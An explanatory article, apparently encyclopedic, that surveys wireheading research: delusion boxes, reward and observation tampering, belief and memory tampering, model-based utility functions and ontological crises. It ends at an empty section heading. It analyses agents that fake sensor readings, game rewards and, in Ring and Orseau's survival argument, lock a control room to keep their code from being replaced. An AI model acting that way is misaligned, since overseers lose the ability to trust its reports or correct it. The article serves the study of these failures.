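# Delusion boxes and agents that tamper with their own world models

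## Goals, observations and beliefs, and how an agent can corrupt them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a chess program or a self-driving car. No agent has direct access to the world that its goal concerns, so it must judge whether it is succeeding from its sensor readings, its record of past readings and the model of the world it has built from them. An agent that could interfere with these might therefore make its goal appear achieved without achieving it. Researchers call this wireheading, a broad term for obtaining the signal of success by interfering with how that signal is produced.

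*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates the problem with a chess player that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable player will try to win, but a more capable one may find that it can alter its own sensors so that they always report the maximum reward. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models the problem formally with a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it.

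Wireheading is also relevant to Steve Omohundro's argument that a planning agent will protect its goal from change, since a later self with a different goal would do less to achieve the current goal. Whether similar reasoning leads an agent to keep its beliefs accurate is a harder question, and the answer depends on what the goal refers to.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose the agent is a self-driving car that must reach a certain address by six o'clock. An action is anything the car can choose to do at a given moment, such as turning left. An observation is the information it receives in return, such as a GPS position reading. The history is the sequence of all actions and observations so far. The prior is the set of probabilities the car holds before it has any history. For example, the car might start with a 10% probability that a bridge on its route is closed, then revise that probability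 as readings come in.

The world model is the agent's internal representation of its environment and of how its actions change it. For the car, this is a map showing its own estimated position, and predictions such as "a left turn here leads onto the bridge". When writers in this field say that an agent believes or knows something, they mean that its world model gives it a high probability, and they make no claim about consciousness.

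A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is by the agent's goal. The car's function might give 1 to being at the address by six and 0 to everything else. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by how probable the agent thinks it is. In Everitt and Hutter's notation, the expected utility of an action *a* is

V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) · u(s)

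where *s* runs over the states the action might lead to, B(s | a) is the agent's probability that *a* leads to *s*, and u(s) is the utility of that state. If the car gives the bridge a 0.9 chance of getting it there on time and the tunnel a 0.7 chance, the two routes have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and it takes the bridge.

Many agents have no utility function over states. In reinforcement learning, the designers supply a reward, a number that the agent receives along with its observations, and the agent tries to maximize the total over time. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. The chess player's reward function returns 1 or −1 depending on the result of the finished game.

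The idealised version of such an agent is AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI's prior covers every computable environment and, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, gives exponentially more weight to simpler ones. AIXI picks the actions with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all of these environments. No computer can run it, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents it as a formal definition more than an algorithm. Theorists still use it to study what a reward-maximising agent would do if it were not held back by limited intelligence.

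### What a goal can refer to

If a self-driving car can tamper with its own equipment, "be at the address by six" could describe any of three different goals.

An agent with an observation-based goal computes success from what it observes, including any reward signal. A car with this kind of goal succeeds if its receiver shows the address at six. With a state-based goal, the agent computes success from the state of the world as its world model represents it, so the car predicts where it will be at six and scores that predicted location. A designer could also score what the agent will later believe. The car would then succeed to the extent that it is confident at six that it has arrived.

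An example in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) illustrates the difference. A hypothetical car discovers a fault in its satellite receiver and can use it to appear to be at its destination. Suppose also that the receiver is the car's only evidence of its position, and that the car can erase the record of having used the fault. The table gives the expected score of three plans under each goal, as the car would calculate it before leaving the garage.

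| Plan | Goal: the receiver shows the address | Goal: the car is at the address | Goal: the car will believe it is at the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive over the bridge | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stay in the garage and fake the reading | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake the reading and erase the record of doing so | 1 | 0 | close to 1 |

The three cars have the same world model and plan equally well, but only the car with the state-based goal drives. The car with the observation-based goal stays in the garage and has no need to deceive itself. The car that scores its later beliefs gains nothing from a faked reading that it remembers faking, so it has to corrupt its memory too.

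The last two columns are easy to confuse because a state-based goal also depends on beliefs, namely those the agent has while it is choosing. Everitt and Hutter (2019) point out that an agent which scores future states by its current beliefs has no interest in giving its future self "unwarranted happiness". To build an agent that did have this interest, a designer would have to make it score predicted states of its own mind instead of predicted states of the world.

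### Where corruption can enter

The most obvious target is the agent's sensors. An agent might glue a picture in front of its camera so that the task looks finished. Observation tampering means changing the inputs used to judge success without changing what they are meant to measure. Everitt and Hutter call it RF-input tampering (RF stands for reward function). They also list a real case in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand so that it seemed to a human evaluator to be holding the object.

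Everitt and Hutter define observation tampering by the features that matter to the task. An agent tampers when it pushes the relationship between those features and its input outside the range of variation the designers intended. Under this definition, an agent can turn its head without tampering, even though that changes what its camera shows, but putting a picture in front of the lens can be tampering because the camera then shows the picture, even if it still works correctly.

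The reward function is another target. If a computer program calculates the reward, an agent might break into the program and rewrite it so that every state earns the maximum, which is called reward function tampering. In reward gaming, by contrast, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function without changing it. The usual example is a boat-racing agent whose designers had written a bad reward function. It circled endlessly through the same targets for points, crashing into other boats, and never won the race.

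An agent's memory can be corrupted too. Theoretical models such as AIXI usually assume a perfect record of everything the agent has done and seen. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) objects that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can modify it. A delivery robot might delete its record of a dropped parcel and then expect payment for a full load.

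Finally, an agent could alter its world model, and so change the conclusions it draws from evidence. A robot that counts diamonds in a collecting area might adjust its model to represent rocks as diamonds. Its count would then be wrong even if its cameras worked and its records were complete. Altering memory and altering the world model are both forms of belief tampering, in which an agent changes its own later beliefs, memory or world model other than by learning from evidence.

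### Faked inputs and false beliefs

An agent that fakes its own sensor readings may have no false beliefs, even though the phrase "delusion box" suggests that it is deluded. The chess player that has set its sensor to report 1 can predict with perfect accuracy that the sensor will report 1. Its world model can also contain the fact that it has lost the game, but that fact does not enter its calculation because its goal refers to the report.

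Everitt and Hutter's 2019 paper describes a small board game in which the agent needs accurate beliefs in order to cheat. The agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear to be in a goal area. The agent and the reward function share one camera, which shows the agent's own square and the eight around it. The agent can visit a special square to add a fake diamond to this view, and the fake stays in view as the agent moves. The agent earns most by covering all nine squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. But it cannot see where it is going with its camera covered, so it does well to scout the route first and keep an accurate memory of it.

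When the agent and its reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason not to fake the readings, because it would lose information about the world that it may need. If the reward function has its own camera, that reason disappears, because the agent can fake that camera's feed and still observe the world through the other.

An agent can also form false beliefs when nothing has corrupted its inputs. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of a pistol lying on a table. Someone whose world model represents it as a hair dryer may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair, even though his goal is ordinary and he has tampered with nothing.

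The two failures need different fixes. Better evidence would save the man with the pistol, but it would not stop an agent that already knows its readings are fake from wireheading, and it might even help that agent keep people away from the camera. Protecting accurate beliefs is therefore not enough to prevent wireheading, and an agent's wireheading is not evidence that its beliefs are false.

### Where the idea came from

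The "wire" in wireheading goes back to experiments on rats. James Olds put an electrode in a rat's brain and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current as it moved about an open field. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received a shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). Olds and Milner's *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever just for a brief pulse to the septal area of the brain, as NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* recounts. In work Olds described two years later, some rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, at up to 5,000 presses an hour, a figure given in Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

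Hibbard considers the delusion box a precise analogy to this set-up for agents that learn from reward, because in both an action raises the reward signal directly. He finds no such exact parallel for agents without a reward signal. The comparison is also limited because the experimenters implanted the electrode and built the lever, so the rats only had to discover that pressing it felt good, or at least was worth repeating. The experiments show that an animal will take such a shortcut when somebody provides one, but not that it would plan to make one, and they provide little evidence about what the rats believed.

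In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asks the reader to imagine neuropsychologists who can give a person any experience by stimulating the brain. The person would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached. They would not know about the tank, so the machine supplies both faked inputs and false beliefs. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He argued that people want to write the novel, not just feel as if they had, that they care what kind of person they are, and that they want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans could build. In a later passage he describes a man who is happy because he believes his wife is faithful and his children love him. In fact she is unfaithful and they detest him, so he does not have what he wants, which is for those beliefs to be true.

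In their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter apply this debate to machines. In their version, an agent that maximises reward would enter the experience machine, but an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not. The parallel works because the person decides before plugging in, while still aware that the experiences will be fake. It is limited as evidence, though, because Nozick was asking what makes a life good, and he held that connection to reality matters whether or not anyone desires it. An engineer can't use his argument to work out which goal a particular machine will end up with.

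The argument about ideal machines also predates the formal models. According to the online forum LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued in a message to the SL4 mailing list that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel. AIXI ranks plans by the total reward it expects. If its reward comes from a button that people press when they are pleased, it can get the button pressed by pleasing them or by taking over the button. If AIXI's world model predicts that controlling the button means maximum reward from then on, no amount of good work can score higher, and the users can no longer train it to do what they want.

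Hibbard notes in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* that Hutter had already discussed whether an agent might corrupt the source of its rewards. Hutter thought AIXI would probably not hack its reward where doing so did nothing for its long-term survival, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the later effects. This argument assumes that hacking the reward is dangerous. An agent that could safely seize the reward channel would have no such reason to leave it alone, so the dispute could not get much further until somebody specified exactly the agent, the environment and the means of tampering.

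## The delusion box: four idealised agents with control over their own inputs

In their 2011 paper, Ring and Orseau took an idealised agent closely modelled on AIXI, gave it a device for rewriting its own inputs, and asked what it would do with the device under four different utility functions. They argue that agents built to earn reward, reach a goal or predict their inputs would use the device to cheat, while an agent built to gain knowledge would not use it consistently.

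### The agent and the box

In the model, an environment is a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. The agent does not know which program it faces, so it begins with a prior, ρ, over all possible programs and rules out any that would not have produced the observations so far. The symbol ρ(h) stands for the total prior probability of the programs still consistent with the history h. If the agent starts with four equally probable programs and its first observation rules out three, ρ(h) falls from 1 to 0.25.

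Each agent also has a utility function u, which gives every history a number, and a horizon function w, which sets how much utility counts at each future step. At time t the agent takes the action a with the highest value v(ha), where

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

The top line gives an action's expected value over every observation o that could follow it. The bottom line gives the value of a history of length |h| as its weighted utility plus the value of the best next action. Because each line depends on the other, the agent evaluates an action much as a chess program evaluates a move, by working through the possible replies, its own best answers to them, and so on. Ring and Orseau accept that the agent, like AIXI, may be incomputable, because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy.

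The environment has two parts, an inner environment and a delusion box that sits between it and the agent. The inner environment contains everything the agent would ordinarily act on. When it produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d and passes the result, o = d(oᵉ), to the agent. The agent writes d itself, since each of its actions consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At the start, d is the identity function, which leaves observations unchanged.

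A warehouse robot, for example, might receive a camera picture and a supervisor's rating between 0 and 1. It could send the box a program that replaces only the rating with 1, or one that also replaces the picture. The inner environment has no access to the program. The other part of the robot's action would still drive the wheels, so using the box would take no time away from anything else.

Since the program is part of the action, and the history includes all actions, the agent has a complete record of what it told the box to do. It therefore knows which observations it has faked. In this model, the agent can tamper with its observations but not its memory, an assumption that Orseau and Ring dropped in their later work on memory.

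### The agent that seeks reward

The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is the reward in its latest observation, u(h) = r, where r lies between 0 and 1. Its horizon function weights every step equally up to a fixed number of steps ahead. If the delusion box exists, the agent can get the maximum utility at every step by having the box replace the reward with 1.

Ring and Orseau calculate how confident in the box's existence the agent must be before it is bound to use it. Let P(DB) be the probability it gives to the box being there, and let r now stand for the average reward it expects without using the box. An agent that uses the box gets 1 per step if the box exists. Even if it gets nothing otherwise, its expected reward is at least P(DB). An agent that ignores the box gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not, so its expected reward is at most

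P(DB) · r + (1 − P(DB)) · 1 = 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r)

Using the box must be better once the lowest value of using it exceeds the highest value of ignoring it:

P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r)

P(DB) · (2 − r) > 1

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r)

If the warehouse robot expects an average rating of 0.5 for honest work, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A robot that expects higher ratings for honest work has less to gain from the box, so it takes more confidence to guarantee that it will switch.

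The agent switches at the threshold at the latest, and may switch much earlier. The derivation assumes that if there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing, while honest work earns a perfect score. If instead the program has no effect when there is no box, and honest work earns r in either case, then trying the box is worth P(DB) + (1 − P(DB)) · r, which is greater than r for any P(DB) above zero. A robot that expects 0.9 from honest work and gives the box a 1% chance of existing would expect 0.901 from trying it.

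Once the agent is certain that the box works, its ordinary actions no longer affect its score. It gets 1 whether the robot delivers parcels, drives in circles or stands still. Ring and Orseau's agent breaks ties lexicographically, taking whichever equally good action comes first in a fixed ordering. Its behaviour in the warehouse would then depend on that ordering, not on the supervisor's wishes.

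They add that a Gödel machine would not prevent this. A Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will increase its expected utility. Requiring this proof would not help here, because the box really is the better choice according to the agent's own utility function.

### The agent that seeks a goal

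The goal-seeking agent has a utility of 1 at the step when it achieves its goal and 0 at every other step. It can achieve the goal only once, and it judges whether it has done so from its observations alone. The horizon function halves the value of success with each step of delay, so the agent prefers to finish quickly.

Suppose the warehouse robot's goal is to receive three readings in a row: a parcel's barcode, the label of the right loading bay and a delivery receipt. Producing them honestly takes ten actions, but the box can produce them in three steps. The honest route is worth 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024. The faked route is worth 2⁻³, or 1/8, if the box exists. The robot will therefore use the box once

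P(DB) · 1/8 > 1/1024

or P(DB) > 1/128, which is about 0.8%. In general, the threshold is 2 raised to the power of the number of faked observations minus the number of real actions. If the honest route also took three steps, the threshold would be 1, and the robot would have no reason to cheat.

The threshold is very low mostly because the agent discounts future success so steeply. If success lost only 1% of its value with each step, the same robot would need P(DB) > 0.99⁷, or about 0.93. Ring and Orseau's argument that goal-seekers use the box would still hold, but the robot would have to be nearly sure that the box existed before trying to use it.

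### The agent that predicts

The prediction-seeking agent has a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. It predicts whichever observation its prior and history make most probable. It can do well by making its inputs easier to predict, though designers might hope it would learn how the world works instead.

Ring and Orseau base their argument on how many mistakes the agent makes while learning. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so the agent learns that the true environment is q after about −log ρ(q) mistakes, where ρ(q) is the prior probability of q. The true environment is one of many that contain a delusion box. Together these have a higher prior probability than the true one alone, so the agent needs fewer mistakes to learn that there is a box than to learn everything else about its world. For example, if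 the true environment had a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the environments with a box had a combined probability of 2⁻²⁰, the agent would need about 1,000 mistakes to identify the true environment but only about 20 to become confident that there was a box.

At that point the agent can program the box to output an endless string of zeros and predict every one of them. If it kept learning about the warehouse, it would only make more mistakes.

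### The agent that seeks knowledge

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as it can, so its utility is u(h) = −ρ(h). (This falls outside the paper's range of 0 to 1 for utilities, but adding 1 would fix that without changing any of the agent's choices.) The agent counts only the utility at a single step, a fixed distance ahead. It looks for observations it does not expect, because these rule out the most environments.

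The box is of little use to the knowledge-seeking agent. If the agent makes the box output a string of zeros, it can't rule out any environment that contains a box, because all of them would have produced the same zeros. Faked observations can therefore never bring ρ(h) below the combined probability of those environments. To lower it further, the agent needs real observations that help it find out which of them it is in. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", which still allows for occasional use.

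The table compares the four agents.

| Agent | Utility | Use of the box | What it still learns about the inner environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | Sets the reward to 1 | Everything else in its observations |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal | Outputs the shortest sequence that meets the goal | Nothing while the faked sequence runs |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each correct prediction | Outputs a predictable sequence | Nothing |
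| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | Does not use it consistently | Everything, whenever it leaves the box alone |

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a person taking drugs, except that it can still reason and receive information about the world. The goal-seeker and the predictor blind themselves, which Ring and Orseau think is closer to the human case. But like the chess player that faked its own sensor, these two agents need not end up with any false beliefs.

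An observation-based goal does not always lead an agent to use the box. The other three agents can write the observations that score well for them. The knowledge-seeker's utility also depends only on its history, but it scores well only when it learns something it could not have predicted, and it can predict the output of a program it wrote itself.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

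So far the agents are immortal and have nothing to lose by using the box. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and change it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is there. Each action now has a third part, the agent's proposed next version of its own code. In a companion paper they had already found that agents that can modify themselves become mortal, meaning that a change to their code can leave them unable to optimise their utility function.

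For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step when its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that, under certain conditions, an optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like a survival agent.

In the argument, the agent's code can be only the original or a "simpleton" that repeats the same action forever and has the box set the reward to 0. While the original code is running, the agent does best by having the box set the reward to 1, so it receives 1 with its original code and 0 as the simpleton. The survival agent gets the same scores in the same situations, and since both agents look equally far ahead, they make the same choices.

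Suppose the warehouse robot is planning for the next ten steps and expects a technician to replace its code with the simpleton after step four. It will collect a total reward of 4 if it keeps delivering parcels, but 10 if it locks the control room and keeps its original code for all ten steps. The supervisor's real ratings make no difference because the robot never receives them as reward. In the immortal case, the robot had no reason to prefer one ordinary action to another, but now it has a reason to prefer those that protect its code.

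This result complicates Hutter's suggestion that AIXI would not hack its reward if doing so did not help it survive in the long term. Ring and Orseau's agent both hacks its reward and protects itself. It can do both because it overwrites only the reward, so it can still detect danger from its other observations.

However, the reward-seeker protects its code only as far as its supply of reward depends on that code. If there were a third possible program that only kept the box set to 1, then in an environment with no other threats the reward-seeker would do just as well after turning into it, while the survival agent would score 0. The two agents are equivalent in Ring and Orseau's case because the only alternative code loses the reward.

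A survival agent may not learn much about its surroundings either. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent assigns this environment a high enough probability, it never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

The goal-seeker and the predictor face a harder choice, because they have to block their view of the world to use the box. The goal-seeker might first find somewhere safe, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then fake its observations. Or it might pursue its goal without the box, unless doing so was dangerous. The predictor also has reason to protect its code, since a replacement that let the real observations through would make many wrong predictions. But to watch for threats it has to look at a world it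 cannot fully predict, and each mistake lowers its utility.

The knowledge-seeker needs to survive to keep choosing informative actions, and the threat of losing its code makes it more cautious. But staying alive in a world where it learns nothing new gives it no extra utility, so Ring and Orseau argue that its behaviour does not reduce to that of a survival agent.

### How much the arguments establish

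Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" and "arguments" and give proofs only where they can. Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), also observes that the arguments for the agents that use the box are written formally but are not complete proofs. The arguments vary in strength. The thresholds for the reward-seeker and the goal-seeker follow from the assumptions by simple algebra. The knowledge-seeking and survival results apply to optimal agents that already know their true environment, and Ring and Orseau expect but do not prove that agents that have to learn about it will behave similarly.

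They also assume that the agent has explored enough to give the box as high a probability as the argument needs. The thresholds show what the agent will do once it is confident that the box exists, but an agent like AIXI may never become confident. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) explain in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that AIXI does not in general explore enough to guarantee that its behaviour becomes optimal in the long run. They also tested simplified versions of AIXI in small computer-generated mazes containing dispensers that gave reward. In one maze, the agent settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one, even though it had explored much of the maze. None of these mazes contained a delusion box, but an agent could miss a box for the same reason.

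How easy the box would be to find depends on the system. Ring and Orseau think an intelligent agent is likely to find such a shortcut, since any real-world agent will have a good deal of control over its immediate surroundings. Their model does not test this, because it gives the agent a perfect box from the start that takes no effort to use. A real robot might have to use time and energy to reach its own sensors, and people might notice and stop it. These obstacles would lower the value of tampering and raise the thresholds.

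### Knowledge-seekers and random noise

The knowledge-seeker looks for observations it cannot predict, which include random noise. This causes no trouble in Ring and Orseau's model, because every environment there is deterministic and always gives the same observations in response to the same actions. Even random-looking digits therefore help the agent identify which program is running, since each new digit rules out some of the alternatives. But if the world contains real chance, an observation can be unpredictable even when the agent has nothing left to learn about its source.

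Aslanides and colleagues separate the two sources of unpredictability by writing the probability of an observation e as

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e)

where the sum runs over the possible environments ν, w(ν) is the agent's confidence that ν is the true one, and ν(e) is the probability of e in that environment. Suppose the agent does not know whether a lamp behind a door is on. It gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two environments, and in each of them the answer is certain. Now suppose that it is about to toss a coin that it knows to be fair. It has no doubt about which environment it is in, but that environment gives heads a probability of 0.5. In both cases ξ(e) is 0.5, although only the lamp can teach the agent anything.

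The 2011 utility function does not distinguish between them. In a world with chance, it rewards the agent for reaching a history to which it had given a low probability. Looking at the lamp halves that probability once, and looking again does not change it. Each coin toss halves it, so ten tosses bring it below 0.001. The agent would do better to keep tossing the coin than to open the door.

Aslanides and colleagues show how this can trap an agent that has the same form of utility function. The designer only has to add a tile that produces random observations from a set large enough that each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring the maze. The agent then stays and watches the noise. A reward dispenser that paid out 75% of the time had a similar effect. In one version of the maze, the agent knew everything except the dispenser's location. Once it had found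 the dispenser, only the random payouts were still unpredictable, so it stayed there.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, proposed a repair called KL-KSA. This agent's utility is its information gain, which is how much an observation reduces its uncertainty about which environment it is in. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is one bit for two equally likely possibilities and zero for a certainty. Looking at the lamp reduces the agent's uncertainty from one bit to zero, so it gains one bit. Tossing the fair coin does not change its beliefs, so it gains nothing. The paper shows that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take.

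Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the original knowledge-seeker's preference for real observations may depend on the delusion box being unable to generate random ones. If the agent could write a program that tossed coins, it could give itself an endless supply of improbable observations without looking at the world. The repaired agent, KL-KSA, would gain nothing from such a program, because it would already know that the tosses were random, and running the program would block observations it might learn from.

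Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for building artificial general intelligence. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes such an agent as fully autonomous because it needs no teacher. Its only aim is to explore its world completely, which makes it unsuitable for most work that people would want done. In one maze experiment by Aslanides and colleagues, a knowledge-seeking agent (KL-KSA) found the reward dispenser early, ignored it and went on to explore more than 90% of the maze. A warehouse robot of this kind would deliver a parcel only if it could learn something by doing so. Hibbard, replying to Ring and Orseau, kept the agent's task but defined its utility on the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly on its observations.

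## Goals defined on a learned model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes building agents that judge success by their model of the world rather than directly by their observations. He uses his own dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them as he writes, so he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs themselves, and he judges how they are from his mental model of the house. Watching a film changes what he sees but not this model, because he knows that films are make-believe.

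### From history to model to utility

First, the agent looks for the model that best explains its history. Ring and Orseau's agent keeps every program that fits its observations, while Hibbard's settles on one program, which may include chance. If h is the history of actions and observations, the agent chooses the program q with the highest value of

P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions. The prior ρ(q) halves with every extra bit in the program's length. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that alternates between 1 and 0 gives the same sequence a probability of 1. The agent therefore prefers the alternating program unless it is at least three bits longer.

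The agent then computes utility from the internal states of the chosen program. Let z be one possible history of those states, such as where the dogs have been at each moment. The utility of the agent's history is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where u_q(h, z) is the utility of that history of states and P(z | h, q) is its probability. If Hibbard's model gives a probability of 0.9 to the dogs being safe in the kitchen and 0.1 to their having escaped, and only the first has a utility of 1, then u(h) is 0.9. The agent plans ahead with the same equations as before, using this new u(h).

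An agent cannot score the states of a model it has not learned yet. Hibbard therefore gives the agent a training period, in which a separate utility function makes it explore, before it switches to the model-based utility function.

### Two small worlds with a delusion box

Hibbard tries the design in two very simple worlds. One contains, in effect, an on-off switch that keeps its setting for four steps and is then reset at random, with on and off equally likely. The agent has a sensor that shows the setting and a delusion box that can replace the reading with any value the agent chooses. At each step the agent bets on the next setting and scores 1 if it is right.

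During training, the agent can turn the delusion box on for a step or two, change the reading, and turn the box off. The sensor then returns to its earlier value. Something other than the sensor must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs one variable for the switch, which the goal refers to, and another for the reading.

With the box off, the agent bets correctly on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so its average score is

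(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

With the box always on, the agent can't see the switch, so every bet is a guess that scores 0.5 on average. If the goal referred to the sensor reading instead of the switch, the agent could bet on a value and then have the box display it, which would score 1 every time.

| What the agent bets on | Box off | Box always on |
|---|---|---|
| The switch (state-based goal) | 0.875 | 0.5 |
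| The sensor reading (observation-based goal) | 0.875 | 1 |

Hibbard's other world has three variables, each true or false. They follow a fixed rule, except that at every step one of them has a 1% chance of taking the opposite value. The agent's sensors show two of the variables, and it scores 1 for correctly inferring the third. The third always equals what one of the visible variables was a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can get it right every time. After one step with the box on, the agent has to rely on the rule, which is 99% reliable. Errors build up the longer the box stays on, until the agent is only guessing.

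In both worlds, the agent leaves the box off because of the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it can observe something before deciding. In the world with the switch, this is 0.875 − 0.5, or 0.375 per step. Faking the reading wouldn't change the switch, so the agent would lose information and gain nothing.

### What the examples do not settle

Hibbard says he has two examples but no proof covering a broad class of agents. In both examples, the agent bets on something it cannot influence, so it can score well only by knowing the answer. Most useful goals also require an agent to change the world, and the examples do not test whether an agent would keep observing the world when acting mattered more than knowing.

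The agent also has less reason to watch than it would appear from the averages. In the world with the switch, it needs to look only once every four steps, just after chance has reset the switch, and could leave the box on for the other three and still average 0.875. Hibbard points out more generally that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything that will happen, so it gains nothing from further observations. It would have no motive to use the box or avoid it, so a small saving in energy could determine its choice.

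The agent may also learn the wrong model. Hibbard argues that in the three-variable world the agent is very likely to find the right one. He supports this with a short program that searched 1,458 possible sets of simple rules and found that only the true rules, written in two equivalent ways, reproduced the pattern. But the random flips might coincide with one of the agent's actions, and the agent might then conclude that the action caused them. Also, no known algorithm finds the best program in general, so a real agent would have to use an approximation.

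Even if an agent's model is perfect, the agent still has to identify which part of it the goal is about. The designers of a learning agent have to write the goal before they know what the model will contain, whereas the designers of a chess program can define winning in terms of a board they programmed themselves. Hibbard's solution is to write a specification, which could consist of text, images or recordings, and have the agent match it to something in the model after learning the model. For the goal "John Smith is healthy", the agent would have to find both John Smith and his health in the model.

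In the three-variable world, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed". It works because exactly one variable fits. If the sensors showed all three, no variable would match, and if they showed only one, the specification would be ambiguous. Hibbard says an agent that finds no match may fail or keep learning to try to find one. He assumes that a matching algorithm exists and does not discuss how it would work.

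A wrong match may be harder to notice, because the agent keeps operating as usual. Suppose designers specify the goal "a diamond on the pedestal" with a thousand photographs. The agent's model may have one variable for a diamond being on the pedestal and another for the camera showing one there. The photographs fit both. If the agent picks the second, it can achieve its goal by putting a picture in front of the lens, even though the goal is formally about the state of its model.

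### When the agent replaces its model

A correct match may not last, because the agent may later find a better model that divides the world differently. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls the states and objects in a model its ontology. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case it can no longer work out what its goal requires.

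An agent like AIXI avoids this crisis because its goal refers to a reward signal, which stays the same whichever model it adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent may manipulate the signal. A goal defined on the model removes the incentive to manipulate the signal, but it may lose its meaning when the model changes.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal by mapping each state of the new model to states of the old one. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers there are five locations. De Blanc's program looks for a way to translate between the two models, in both directions, that makes their predictions about movements and sensor readings as similar as possible.

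The best result from ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and the locations next to them to their old counterparts. The program split the new middle location about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore gives a utility of 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else, as most people would expect. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for a large model.

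The corridor is also an easy case, because only one place looks like the right-hand end. Suppose the agent learned instead that the building has a side room with a mural that looks exactly like the right-hand end. De Blanc's measure gives an infinite penalty to any translation that rules out a reading the new model predicts. In the old model, only the right-hand end could produce the reading the agent gets from the mural, so the translation has to map the side room at least partly to the right-hand end. The agent would then gain some utility by standing in front of the mural.

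### Simulated bunnies

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways the meaning of a goal can shift. In representation drift, ordinary learning changes how the agent interprets its goal, much as a person might come to count cows as pets. In representation hacking, the agent deliberately changes its representations so that its goal seems easier to fulfil. In the paper's example, an agent that values cute, fluffy bunnies decides to simulate them, which is less trouble than looking after real ones.

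This agent may know that the bunnies are simulated and count them anyway, because its concept of a bunny includes both simulated and living ones. If it edited its model to represent simulated bunnies as living, it would be tampering with its beliefs instead.

Herd and colleagues recommend that an agent choose actions by using its present goals to judge their predicted effects on the world. They would define those goals so that simulations cannot fulfil them, but they think fixed definitions make drift more dangerous. People often keep their values when their beliefs change, as when a Christian loses their faith and goes on helping the poor. They suggest this happens because helping the poor has become rewarding in itself through association with other goals. An agent that acquired values this way might cope better with a new model, but it could just as easily extend its values from real bunnies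 to simulated ones.

### Asking a model what it knows

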